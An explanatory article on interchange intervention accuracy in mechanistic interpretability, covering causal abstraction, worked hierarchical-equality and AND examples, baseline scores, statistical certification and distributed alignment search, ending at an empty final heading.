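# Interchange intervention accuracy and why unrestricted alignment maps make it trivial

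## What does it mean to say that a network implements an algorithm?

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is a score for testing claims that a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers use it in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks into procedures people can follow. They take part of the network's internal state on one input, swap it into the network's run on another input, and count how often the output matches what the algorithm gives under the corresponding swap. This requires an alignment map, which specifies which part of the network corresponds to each quantity in the algorithm. Researchers usually search for this map or train it.

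*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm perfectly if the alignment map is unrestricted. The paper also reports 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

### Networks, causal models and interventions

A neural network of the kind discussed here is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer takes the input, a list of numbers, and computes a new list. Each later layer computes another list from the previous one, and the last layer's list is the output. Each number in an intermediate list is the activation of one unit (or neuron), and the whole list is the hidden state at that layer for that input. A typical layer multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and then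 applies a non-linear function to each entry. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A researcher can record every activation in a neural network, overwrite any of them and rerun the network as often as she likes, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. In one sense, the weights and multiplications already give a complete explanation of any output, but not one that anyone can use. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) places the usable explanation at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level of analysis, above the individual weights and below the facts about which input gives which output.

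To compare a network with an algorithm, it helps to write both as the same kind of object, and this literature uses causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values, plus a rule for each variable that computes its value from certain other variables, called its parents. Applying the rules in order, starting with the variables that have no parents, gives every variable a value. A network already fits this description, with its units as the variables and its weights as part of the rules. In a comparison of several methods for relating networks to algorithms, published on the AI alignment discussion site Alignment Forum, Erik points out that a causal model without loops or randomness is the same thing as a computational graph, described in different terms.

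The causal vocabulary is useful because it lets us describe interventions. In an intervention, the experimenter overrides the rule for one variable by setting it to a chosen value, regardless of its parents' values, and reruns the model with every other rule unchanged. Only that variable and those that depend on it can change. In a network, this means overwriting some activations partway through a run and then running the remaining layers as usual.

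### The running example

Hierarchical equality is a task from the psychology of relational reasoning. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether "the first two are equal" has the same truth value as "the last two are equal". The answer is yes for two circles followed by two stars, and also for a circle and a star followed by a square and a moon, since both pairs differ. The answer is no for two circles followed by a square and a moon. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that humans and chimpanzees succeed at the task, while pigeons and other primates have not shown success. Psychologists like the task because it requires comparing two relations, and some have argued that only a system that manipulates symbols could do it.

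An algorithm for it suggests itself at once:

- $B_1$: are items 1 and 2 equal?
- $B_2$: are items 3 and 4 equal?
- $C$: do $B_1$ and $B_2$ have the same truth value?

This can be drawn as a small tree, with arrows from items 1 and 2 to $B_1$, from items 3 and 4 to $B_2$, and from $B_1$ and $B_2$ to the output $C$. There is no arrow from item 1 to $B_2$, or from any item directly to $C$. $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the inner variables, which are neither inputs nor outputs.

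Suppose each item is 0 or 1 and the input is (1, 0, 0, 1). Both pairs differ, so $B_1$ and $B_2$ are False and $C$ is True. If we then change $B_1$ to True, $B_2$ stays False and $C$ becomes False, even though the input is the same. The algorithm therefore determines what happens when an intermediate value is changed, as well as the right output for each input. A network that really works this way should respond to the same changes in the same way.

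### Why outputs and probes leave the question open

A network that answers all sixteen of these 0/1 inputs correctly might compare the first pair, compare the second pair, and then compare the results. But it would give the same answers if it compared item 1 with item 3, compared item 2 with item 4, and then compared those results, or if it counted the ones and checked whether the count was even. A richer set of items rules out some of these alternatives (circle, circle, star, moon separates the two ways of pairing), but no set of inputs rules out a lookup table that stores the right answer for each of them. These procedures have different inner variables, or none, and all agree only in their outputs.

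So one has to look inside the network, and the older way to do that is with a probe, a classifier that researchers train to read some variable off the hidden state, such as whether the first two items were equal. If the probe does well on new inputs, the hidden state contains that information, but the network may not use it. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a tiny network in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*.

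One example is a network that adds three digits, $i$, $j$ and $k$. Its three hidden units hold $i+j$, $i+j+k$ and $k$. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output equals the middle unit. On the input (1, 2, 3), the hidden state is (3, 6, 3) and the output is 6.

A probe on the first unit recovers $i+j$ without error, since the unit equals $i+j$, and a probe on the third recovers $k$. This shows what the hidden state contains, but it isn't evidence that the network adds the first two digits and then adds the third. If it used that algorithm, overwriting the first unit with 9 would change the answer to 9 + 3 = 12. The network still gives 6, because nothing downstream reads the unit. More training data or a better classifier would not have made the probe informative about how the network gets its answer.

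### Causal abstraction

If the overwriting is what exposed the problem, the natural move is to build the definition out of overwriting. Causal abstraction does this. It requires a translation between network and algorithm under which the two respond to interventions in the same way. Geiger, Harding and Icard write the requirement as

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

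where $\mathcal{L}$ is the network (the low-level model), $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm (the high-level one), and $i$ is an intervention on the network. $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values of all the variables once the rules have run. The translation has two parts: $\tau$ turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and $\omega$ turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm.

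On the left side of the equation, we intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting state. On the right side, we translate the intervention first and then carry it out on the algorithm. The two results must be equal for every intervention that $\omega$ covers, which means that intervening and translating commute. Doing nothing counts as an intervention, so the condition includes agreement on ordinary inputs as its least demanding case.

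Rubenstein and colleagues formulated the condition in 2017 for causal models in general, to establish when two descriptions of one system at different levels of detail are consistent. Beckers and Halpern refined it in 2019, and Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2021. Geiger and colleagues studied a classifier, built on the language model BERT, that judged how pairs of logically intricate sentences relate to each other with 88% accuracy. They found in it part of the tree-shaped reasoning that had generated the dataset. A weaker network, with 46% accuracy, showed no such structure. The 2025 theory in *Causal Abstraction* then broadened the notion of intervention to include changes to quantities spread across many units.

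More variants have appeared since. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, call the commuting condition the fundamental rule of abstraction, but report no consensus on which of its several close variants suits which situation.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Constructive abstraction is about the most literal variant. It assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of units. The groups don't overlap, and some units may belong to none. Each group has a map from the activations of its units to a value of its variable, and these maps together make up $\tau$. An intervention that overwrites a whole group then translates into an intervention on the matching variable. If the equation holds for all such interventions, singly and in combination, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network.

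Geiger, Harding and Icard built a network by hand for which this is true of the hierarchical equality algorithm. It takes four numbers $x_1, \dots, x_4$. The first hidden layer has four units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

If $x_1 = x_2$, then $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both zero. If not, one of them is positive. The second hidden layer has four more units:

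$$g_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4), \quad g_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_3 + h_4 - h_1 - h_2), \quad g_3 = h_1 + h_2, \quad g_4 = h_3 + h_4$$

and the output is $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(g_1 + g_2 - 0.99\,g_3 - 0.99\,g_4)$, where zero means True and anything above zero means False.

The translation assigns the group $\{h_1, h_2\}$ to $B_1$ and $\{h_3, h_4\}$ to $B_2$. Both groups use the same map, which gives True if the two activations are equal and False otherwise. The items correspond to the $x$'s, $C$ corresponds to $y$, and the four units of the second hidden layer are not assigned to any variable.

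For the earlier input (1, 0, 0, 1), the first hidden state is also (1, 0, 0, 1), which translates to $B_1$ = False and $B_2$ = False. The second is (0, 0, 1, 1), and the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1.98) = 0$, or True. So far the network agrees with the algorithm, as any correct network would.

Suppose we overwrite $h_1$ and $h_2$ with (0, 0), the values they take whenever the first two items are equal. The first hidden state becomes (0, 0, 0, 1), the second becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. These values translate to $B_1$ True, $B_2$ False and $C$ False. The other route is to translate the intervention, which gives "set $B_1$ to True", and run the algorithm on the same four items. $B_2$ is False because items 3 and 4 differ, and $C$ is False because $B_1$ and $B_2$ disagree. Both routes give the same values for $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C$.

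One input is not enough to prove this, but we can check the remaining cases with a little algebra. Write $s = h_1 + h_2$ and $t = h_3 + h_4$. Everything after the first hidden layer depends only on these two sums, because $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(|s - t| - 0.99(s + t))$. When the items are 0 or 1, each sum is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it does not. So $y$ is 0 when $s = t$ and 0.01 otherwise, which is the rule for $C$. Replacing one group's values with those from another input affects only that group's sum, just as setting $B_1$ does not affect $B_2$.

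Constructive abstraction, as Geiger and colleagues define it, covers only values that a group reaches on actual inputs. The equation can fail for other values. Suppose one overwrites $h_1$ and $h_2$ with (1, 1), which no input can produce because $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ cannot both be positive. The activations are equal, so the map as worded would read them as True, and the algorithm would give False for the input above. But now $s = 2$ and $t = 1$, so the network's output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - 2.97) = 0$, which means True. This mismatch isn't a counterexample, because the definition excludes (1, 1). The restriction is also why the usual experiment, an interchange intervention, takes its replacement values from a run on a second input instead of making them up.

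Correct answers alone would not have guaranteed any of this, as a second small network shows. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, consider logical AND. Their algorithm copies its two inputs $p$ and $q$ into inner variables $V_1$ and $V_2$, and outputs True if both are True. Their network has two hidden units, with weights rounded here to two decimals:

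$$h_1 = 0.94\,p - 0.34\,q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,p + 0.94\,q$$

The network outputs True when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. The sum is 1.88 when both inputs are 1 and at most 1.28 otherwise, so the output is correct on all four inputs.

Suppose we assign $h_1$ to $V_1$ and $h_2$ to $V_2$. We run the network on $p = 0$, $q = 1$, but overwrite $h_1$ with 0.60, the value it takes when both inputs are 1. In the algorithm, this sets $V_1$ to True. $V_2$ is already True, so the output should be True. The network gets 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below the threshold, so it outputs False. A single mismatch refutes constructive abstraction, but only for this assignment of units to variables. Each unit mixes $p$ with $q$, and a change of coordinates can separate them. Trained networks rarely meet the exact condition under any assignment, so Geiger and colleagues measure how often it holds.

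## How does an interchange intervention work, and what does its accuracy score measure?

An interchange intervention involves two inputs. The network processes the base input, and the source input supplies a value to swap in. Suppose an alignment map assigns some part of a network's hidden state to the variable $B_1$ of the hierarchical equality algorithm ("are items 1 and 2 equal?"). To test that assignment on one pair of inputs, a researcher takes these steps:

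1. Run the network on the source input and store the activations in the part assigned to $B_1$.
2. Run the network on the base input as far as the same layer.
3. Overwrite the $B_1$ part with the stored activations and leave the rest of the hidden state as it is.
4. Run the remaining layers and read the output.
5. Make the same swap in the algorithm: work out $B_1$ from the source input and $B_2$ from the base input, then read $C$.
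6. Check whether the two outputs are the same.

If the map assigns $B_1$ to new coordinates instead of particular units, the researcher converts both hidden states to those coordinates, makes the swap, and converts the result back.

Whatever activations the $B_1$ part holds on the source input count as the value $B_1$ takes on that input, so nobody has to know which activations stand for True. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues point out that this breaks down if two inputs produce identical activations in that part while the algorithm gives $B_1$ different values. The activations then have no consistent translation, and the algorithm does not abstract the network under that map.

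Take (A, A, B, C) as the base and (A, B, C, C) as the source:

| Run of the algorithm | $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A, A, B, C) | True | False | False |
| Source (A, B, C, C) | False | True | False |
| Base, with $B_1$ from the source | False | False | True |

The hand-built network from earlier passes this test. Let A, B and C be the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The first hidden state is (0, 1, 0, 0) on the source and (0, 0, 0, 1) on the base. The first two units belong to $B_1$, so the swap produces (0, 1, 0, 1). The sums $s$ and $t$, which determine everything after this layer, are now both 1. The output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 - 1.98) = 0$, which means True.

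This pair is useful because neither input gives True by itself. If the overwriting had no effect, the network would still give the base's answer, False. If it carried over the source's whole computation, the network would give the source's answer, also False. But a patch that merely scrambled the network could still produce True by chance, so one pair is weak evidence.

### From one pair to a score

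Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which network and algorithm agree. Geiger and colleagues credit the score to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), a paper about training networks to represent chosen variables as well as testing for them. In the notation used earlier, their definition is

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim P}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Out}(\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i))) = \mathrm{Out}(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}))\big]\Big]$$

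- $i$ is one interchange intervention on the network $\mathcal{L}$, including the choice of base input, source input and variable.
- $P$ is the probability distribution from which the researcher draws these interventions.
- As before, $\omega(i)$ is the matching swap in the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$, $\mathrm{Run}$ gives the values of all variables, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's.
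- $\mathrm{Out}$ keeps only the output variable.
- $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 if not.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over draws from $P$.

With a finite sample this is just a proportion, so 920 matches in 1,000 swaps give an IIA of 0.92.

The definition of causal abstraction compares every variable, but IIA compares only outputs. If the source input is always the same as the base input, the swap changes nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. A high score on a badly chosen $P$ may therefore show little more than that the network can do the task.

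### What a patch that does nothing scores

Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality perfectly, and a researcher assigns $B_1$ to a unit that no later layer uses. Overwriting the unit has no effect, so the network always gives the correct answer for the base input. Swapping $B_1$ in the algorithm changes its answer exactly when $B_1$ has different values on the two inputs. If the truth values are balanced and independent, this happens in half of the pairs. The network matches the algorithm in the other half, so the IIA is 50% even though the unit plays no part in the computation.

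Replacing the entire hidden state also gives 50% accuracy. The network then outputs its answer for the source input, which matches the algorithm's output only if $B_2$ is the same on both inputs.

The baseline depends on the data and the algorithm. If $B_1$ is True with probability $q$, independently on the two inputs, patching a dead unit, which changes nothing, scores $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. When the items are drawn at random from ten letters, $q$ is 0.1 and the score is 82%. For logical AND with balanced inputs, the same patch scores 75%, because replacing $V_1$ can change the output only when $V_2$ is True.

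Uninformative input pairs are easy to pick by accident. Laird (2024), in *Distributed Alignment Search*, explains the procedure with an algorithm that decides whether a number lies between two boundaries by checking each boundary separately. In his example, the first check is True on both inputs, so swapping it leaves the output True. The example illustrates the mechanics, but a dead unit would also pass this test.

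The test needs many pairs where the swap should change the output, because a patch that does nothing scores zero on those. It also needs pairs where the swap should leave the output unchanged. Otherwise, with a True/False output, the right answer after the swap is always the opposite of the base's answer, and a patch that always flips the output would score 100%. It helps to report the success rates for the two kinds of pair separately. If each kind makes up half the test, an IIA of 0.9 could mean that the network is right on every swap that should leave the answer alone but on only 80% of those that should change it.

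### The test on language-inference networks

The interchange operation goes back to a 2020 paper by Geiger, Richardson and Potts. A year later, Geiger and colleagues used it in the study of sentence pairs mentioned earlier. The task, natural language inference, is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). They built the sentences from templates. One contradictory pair is "every baker eats no bread" followed by "no angry baker eats no bread." A tree-shaped algorithm determines the label by working out how matching words relate, then matching phrases, and so on up to the whole sentences.

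They tested thirteen positions in the tree separately. For each one, they wrote a simplified algorithm whose only inner variable is the relation between the two matching phrases at that position. For example, the base could be "some happy baker" followed by "no baker", a contradiction. The noun phrase "happy baker" entails "baker", because every happy baker is a baker. The source has "happy person" and "happy baker", where the second phrase is narrower. Putting the source's relation into the base should change the label to neutral, because a group can have members even when a narrower group within it is empty.

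The BERT model has twelve layers and computes a vector for each token (roughly, each word) at each layer. Geiger and colleagues tried dozens of these token-and-layer locations for each variable, overwriting the whole vector each time. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and tested every ordered pair of them, a million swaps for each location.

Instead of IIA, they reported the size of the largest set of examples within which every swap succeeded in both directions. They also required the set to contain at least one "impactful" pair, meaning one where the swap should change the output. For the relation between the object noun phrases (such as "stale bread" and "bread"), the largest set had 383 of the 1,000 examples in BERT and 7 in the weaker network, an LSTM (an older design that reads a sentence word by word). For the other twelve variables, BERT's largest sets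 ranged from 5.5% to 21.4% of the sample, and the LSTM's never exceeded 2.5%.

Probes could decode the noun-phrase relation from nearly every location examined, but swaps succeeded at only a few. The best location for swaps was in the fourth layer, above the object adjective of the first sentence.

Requiring only one impactful pair is lenient, though, because most of the other pairs among the 383 examples could in principle be ones where the swap changes nothing. The LSTM's tiny sets at least show that a network did not pass automatically. Geiger and colleagues also tried similar algorithms, whose inner variable used one more word or one or two fewer. All of them did worse, but the best reached 37.2%, only 11 examples behind, so the evidence for preferring this exact variable to its closest rival is weak.

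### What a perfect score establishes

An algorithm is a constructive abstraction of a network if every swap succeeds, for every base, source and inner variable. In principle, swaps must also succeed when they replace several variables at once, each from its own source. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues test all of these swaps on a hand-built network that handles hierarchical equality with three shapes. The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 pairs of base and source for each inner variable, and replacing both variables from separate sources adds 531,441 combinations. Their code confirms that the network passes every test, so the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of it.

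Double swaps can reveal failures that single swaps miss. A network could keep spare copies of $B_1$ and $B_2$ outside the parts assigned to them, and answer correctly unless both assigned parts differ from their copies. Swapping one variable always succeeds, because the other part still matches its copy. If both are replaced with different values, the network gets the answer wrong. An experimenter who only swapped one variable at a time would give this network an IIA of 1.

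If every swap in the full set succeeds, we learn that each part carries its variable's value and that the later layers use this value as the algorithm requires. We also learn that the network gives the algorithm's answer on every input tested, because the set includes swaps whose source and base are the same input.

A perfect score does not show how the network handles inputs outside the test or activations that no input produces. A different algorithm might also score 1. And if someone searched a large family of maps for one that works, the map may have done some of the computing.

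Testing every swap is rarely possible. Even if a thousand random swaps all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

### Where an abstraction holds and where it fails

A score such as 0.9 is harder to interpret than either extreme. The failures might be random, or they might all come from one kind of input that the network handles differently. The network may also get some answers wrong, which lowers the score but is weak evidence about the map.

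Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, propose a way to locate the failures. They discard inputs that the network gets wrong, choose a candidate map, and test swaps between all pairs in a sample. They then draw a graph of the inputs, joining two if swaps between them succeed in both directions. A set of inputs that are all joined to each other is a region where the abstraction holds exactly on the pairs tested. The 2021 study used the same construction to measure success, whereas Li, Tan and colleagues use it for diagnosis. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which region a new input belongs to.

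Finding the largest such set is computationally hard, and a few failures can break up an otherwise good region. In their experiments, Li and colleagues therefore searched greedily for sets in which at least 98% of the pairs were joined, so the regions they report are nearly exact.

In their first experiment, GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, learned to evaluate "($p$ and $q$) or $r$", where $p$, $q$ and $r$ each compare two tokens. A test of whether one intermediate location held the final answer gave an IIA of about 0.78. The graph split the inputs according to whether "$p$ and $q$" was true. When it is false, the answer is $r$, so a location that holds only $r$ looks as if it holds the answer.

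Arithmetic supports this reading. If $p$, $q$ and $r$ are each true half the time, a location holding only $r$ would score 81%, and a patch that does nothing would score 53%. So the 0.78 was a good score for the wrong variable. Li and colleagues then made "$p$ and $q$" a separate variable and repeated the procedure on it, which separated out $p$. They recovered the whole formula in two rounds, starting from the output alone.

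The second experiment used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google. Each prompt listed ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked who had filled a certain container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the position of the relevant statement in the list. Swaps succeeded in both directions for only 24% of the input pairs, but the hypothesis held well when the question concerned one of the first three statements or the last, and poorly for the six in between. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by inspecting each position, whereas this experiment found it from the graph. Inputs selected by a classifier that used only position had an IIA of 90%, while those selected using features of the model's hidden states had an IIA of 98%.

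The third result concerns Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. The aim was to isolate the language spoken in a city from other facts about the city, such as its country. The map scored only 14.3% on held-out tests, yet the procedure found two regions with an IIA of about 98%, one mostly of English-speaking cities and the other mostly of Spanish-speaking ones. But if every city in a region is English-speaking, no swap should change the answer, and even a dead unit would pass every test. So the 98% is not evidence that the map has found the language variable, even for those cities. Li and colleagues treat the result as a failure of the map, which separates languages only coarsely and fails on swaps between them. The graph omits the 2021 requirement of an impactful pair, and adding it would guard against mistaking such regions for successes.

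Their method also needs a proposed algorithm to start from, and they tried it mostly on algorithms with a single inner variable.

### How precise is the number?

Even with well-chosen pairs, a measured IIA is an estimate from a sample. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) therefore has the researcher first state the distribution of inputs and swaps that the claim covers, then report an interval for the average over that distribution.

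If the number of tests $n$ is fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true score lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one. For 1,000 tests and 95% confidence, this is about 0.043, so a measured 0.9 means somewhere between 0.857 and 0.943. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 takes about 18,400 tests.

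This guarantee fails if the researcher watches the results come in and stops when they look good. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously, so they remain valid if the researcher stops early. In the more efficient version, an imaginary gambler is assigned to each candidate value of the true score, starts with one unit of money, and bets against that value as the results arrive. If the candidate is correct, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Discarding every candidate whose gambler reaches 20 units therefore leaves a 95% interval. When nearly all swaps succeed, this method rules out low candidates quickly.

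Asiaee tried this on a network that classifies handwritten digits. The simpler models were compressed versions of the network that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer, not algorithms a person could read. Each test swapped each retained unit with probability $p$. At $p = 0.1$, the best version had an estimated IIA of 0.990. The betting method needed 64 tests to certify that its true IIA was at least 0.90, while a confidence sequence built from Hoeffding's inequality needed 1,141.

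At $p = 0.5$, the same compressed network scored 0.689, and none of the twelve versions could be certified at 0.90. The only change was how many units each test swapped. At least for models like these, an IIA score is close to meaningless unless the distribution of swaps is reported with it.

Someone who tests fifty locations and reports the best will tend to report one that scored well partly by luck. The simplest correction is to divide $\delta$ by fifty, but no correction of this sort can establish whether the map is sensible. Asiaee acknowledges that the method addresses estimation and leaves open whether the abstraction captures the network's causal structure. The method could also certify the perfect scores that Sutter and colleagues obtained on language models with random weights.

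## How does distributed alignment search find where a variable is held?

A researcher could look for an alignment map by testing each group of units and keeping the best, but a layer of 32 units has about 600 million groups of 16. There may also be no right group, because the network may spread each variable over many units and use each unit for part of several variables. Geiger and colleagues designed distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to handle both problems. It uses gradient descent to learn a rotation of the hidden state, so a variable can lie along a direction that runs across many units.

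### A variable that neither neuron holds

Take a network that solves hierarchical equality and has a layer with only two units. Let $a$ be 1 if the first two items are equal and −1 if they are not, and let $b$ be the same for the last two. The units hold

$$h_1 = a - b, \qquad h_2 = a + b$$

and the later layers output True if $|h_2| > |h_1|$ and False otherwise. The last column of the table shows the same hidden states after a 45-degree rotation.

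| $B_1$ | $B_2$ | $(h_1, h_2)$ | Output | $(y_1, y_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | (0, 2) | True | (1.41, 1.41) |
| True | False | (2, 0) | False | (1.41, −1.41) |
| False | True | (−2, 0) | False | (−1.41, 1.41) |
| False | False | (0, −2) | True | (−1.41, −1.41) |

All four outputs are correct. But $h_1$ is 0 when both pairs match and when neither does, and $h_2$ is 0 in the other two cases, so you can't always tell from either unit alone whether the first pair matched.

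Swapping single units therefore fails. With (A, A, B, C) as the base again and (A, B, C, C) as the source, the hidden states are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and the algorithm outputs True when $B_1$ comes from the source. Swapping $h_1$ gives (−2, 0) and swapping $h_2$ leaves (2, 0), and the network outputs False for both. Over all sixteen combinations of truth values for base and source, either swap scores 50%, the same as a patch that does nothing.

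The rotated coordinates are

$$y_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,a, \qquad y_2 = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}\,b$$

Now $y_1$ depends only on the first pair and $y_2$ only on the second. The base is (1.41, −1.41) and the source is (−1.41, 1.41), so replacing the base's $y_1$ with the source's gives (−1.41, −1.41). Rotating back gives the hidden state (0, −2), and the network correctly outputs True. All sixteen combinations now succeed.

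The rotation only determines which part of a hidden state a swap replaces. It doesn't alter the network, because rotating a hidden state and then rotating it back without a swap recovers the original exactly.

The same fix works for the AND network that failed its test earlier. Its weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the hidden state back by 20 degrees recovers $p$ and $q$, and every swap succeeds. The idea that networks store concepts as patterns across units, with each unit belonging to several patterns, goes back to work by Paul Smolensky and others in the 1980s.

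### The search

In a real layer nobody knows the angle in advance, and there are many dimensions to turn. DAS finds the rotation as follows:

1. Choose a layer with $d$ units and an intervention size $k$, the number of rotated coordinates to assign to the variable.
2. Initialise a $d \times d$ orthogonal matrix $R$. Orthogonal means that multiplying by $R$ preserves all lengths and angles, and that its transpose $R^\top$ undoes it.
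3. Run the network on a base input and a source input as far as the chosen layer, and multiply both hidden states by $R$.
4. Overwrite the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source.
5. Multiply the result by $R^\top$ to rotate it back, and run the remaining layers.
6. Make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and read its output.
7. Compute the cross-entropy, a measure of how far the network's output probabilities are from the algorithm's answer.
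8. Adjust $R$ to reduce the cross-entropy, leaving the network's weights as they are. Return to step 3 with new inputs until training ends.
9. Fix $R$ and measure IIA on pairs that played no part in the training.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 replace the base's hidden state $h_b$ with

$$h' = R^\top\big[(I - P)\,R\,h_b + P\,R\,h_s\big]$$

where $h_s$ is the source's hidden state, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $P$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero. The loss that training reduces is

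$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(b,s)} \log p_R(c_{b,s})$$

Here $c_{b,s}$ is the algorithm's output after the swap, and $p_R(c_{b,s})$ is the probability the patched network gives that output. A pair adds 0.11 to the loss if this probability is 0.9, and 2.30 if it is 0.1. Training needs a loss like this in place of IIA because IIA only counts matches. A tiny change to $R$ usually leaves the count unchanged, so IIA doesn't indicate which way to adjust $R$.

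If the algorithm has two inner variables, the second one gets the next $k$ coordinates and its own source input. During training, Geiger and colleagues sometimes swapped one variable and sometimes both, so their search also had to find an alignment that worked when both were swapped.

DAS uses the algorithm's answers as training labels. For the base and source above, the label is True because the algorithm outputs True, regardless of what the network would do under some other swap. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to make the network output True. A researcher with a different hypothesis would train on different labels and get a different rotation. DAS is therefore supervised learning on labels from the hypothesis under test, and it trains for high IIA.

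### How much does the search fit?

A $16 \times 16$ matrix has 256 entries, but they are not 256 free choices. Orthogonality leaves $d(d-1)/2$ free numbers, or 120. Many of these make no difference to the swap. Turning the $k$ swapped coordinates among themselves changes nothing, because the swap replaces all of them together, and the same holds for the $d-k$ coordinates that stay. Taking away both kinds of turn leaves

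$$\frac{d(d-1)}{2} - \frac{k(k-1)}{2} - \frac{(d-k)(d-k-1)}{2} = k(d-k)$$

This is how many free numbers are needed to specify a $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space. For $d = 16$ and $k = 8$ it is 120 − 28 − 28 = 64. In the two-unit example it is 1, because the only free number is the angle.

Geiger and colleagues trained each rotation for the equality task on 640,000 examples. The search had 64 adjustable numbers, too few to memorise the examples individually. A rotation also can't bend or stretch the space, although their definition would allow any invertible function in its place.

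The ratio is less favorable in large language models. In a layer with 4,096 units, specifying an 8-dimensional subspace takes 32,704 numbers, and specifying a 400-dimensional one takes nearly 1.5 million. This count excludes the researcher's other choices, such as the layer, the intervention size, and which of several training runs to report.

### Results on hierarchical equality

Geiger and colleagues trained small feed-forward networks with three hidden layers on hierarchical equality. Each item was a random vector, and the networks were perfectly accurate even on vectors that were not in the training data. They then used DAS to search each layer for the algorithm with both inner variables, $B_1$ and $B_2$. The intervention size is the number of coordinates per variable.

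| Units per layer | Intervention size | IIA, layer 1 | IIA, layer 2 | IIA, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Best window of adjacent neurons | | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neurons closest to the learned rotation | | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

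These are scores on the training data, from the best of three runs. Held-out scores should be close because there are so few free parameters and so many examples.

The two relations are available in the first layer and mostly gone by the second. The later layers have probably already combined them into the answer, so a swap there can no longer replace one relation and keep the other. Even with one coordinate per variable, distributed alignment search reaches an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.88 in the first layer, well above the best neuron-aligned search.

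Geiger and colleagues also tested an algorithm whose only inner variable is $B_1$. It scored at most 0.90 in the 16-unit network, even though DAS had found a rotation for both relations that scored 1.00, and that rotation should work equally well for $B_1$ alone. If both searches used the same trained network, gradient descent missed a map that exists. A low DAS score is therefore weaker evidence than a high one, since the search may have stopped at a poor solution. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on how $R$ is initialised, so they ran several seeds.

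A third algorithm uses the identity of the first item as its inner variable and does all the comparing in the last step. It scored at most 0.55 in any layer. Training a second rotation inside the subspace that DAS had found for $B_1$, to isolate the first item, gave at most 0.51. So the subspace seems to hold the relation itself, but in the same check on a sentence task, an apparent relation turned out to consist of two stored words.

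Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, which answer at chance. The search could not raise IIA in small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They took this as a sign that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. The result is only partly reassuring, because it also means that a rotation can raise the score of a network that has learned nothing if there are enough random units to search through.

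### Learning the intervention size

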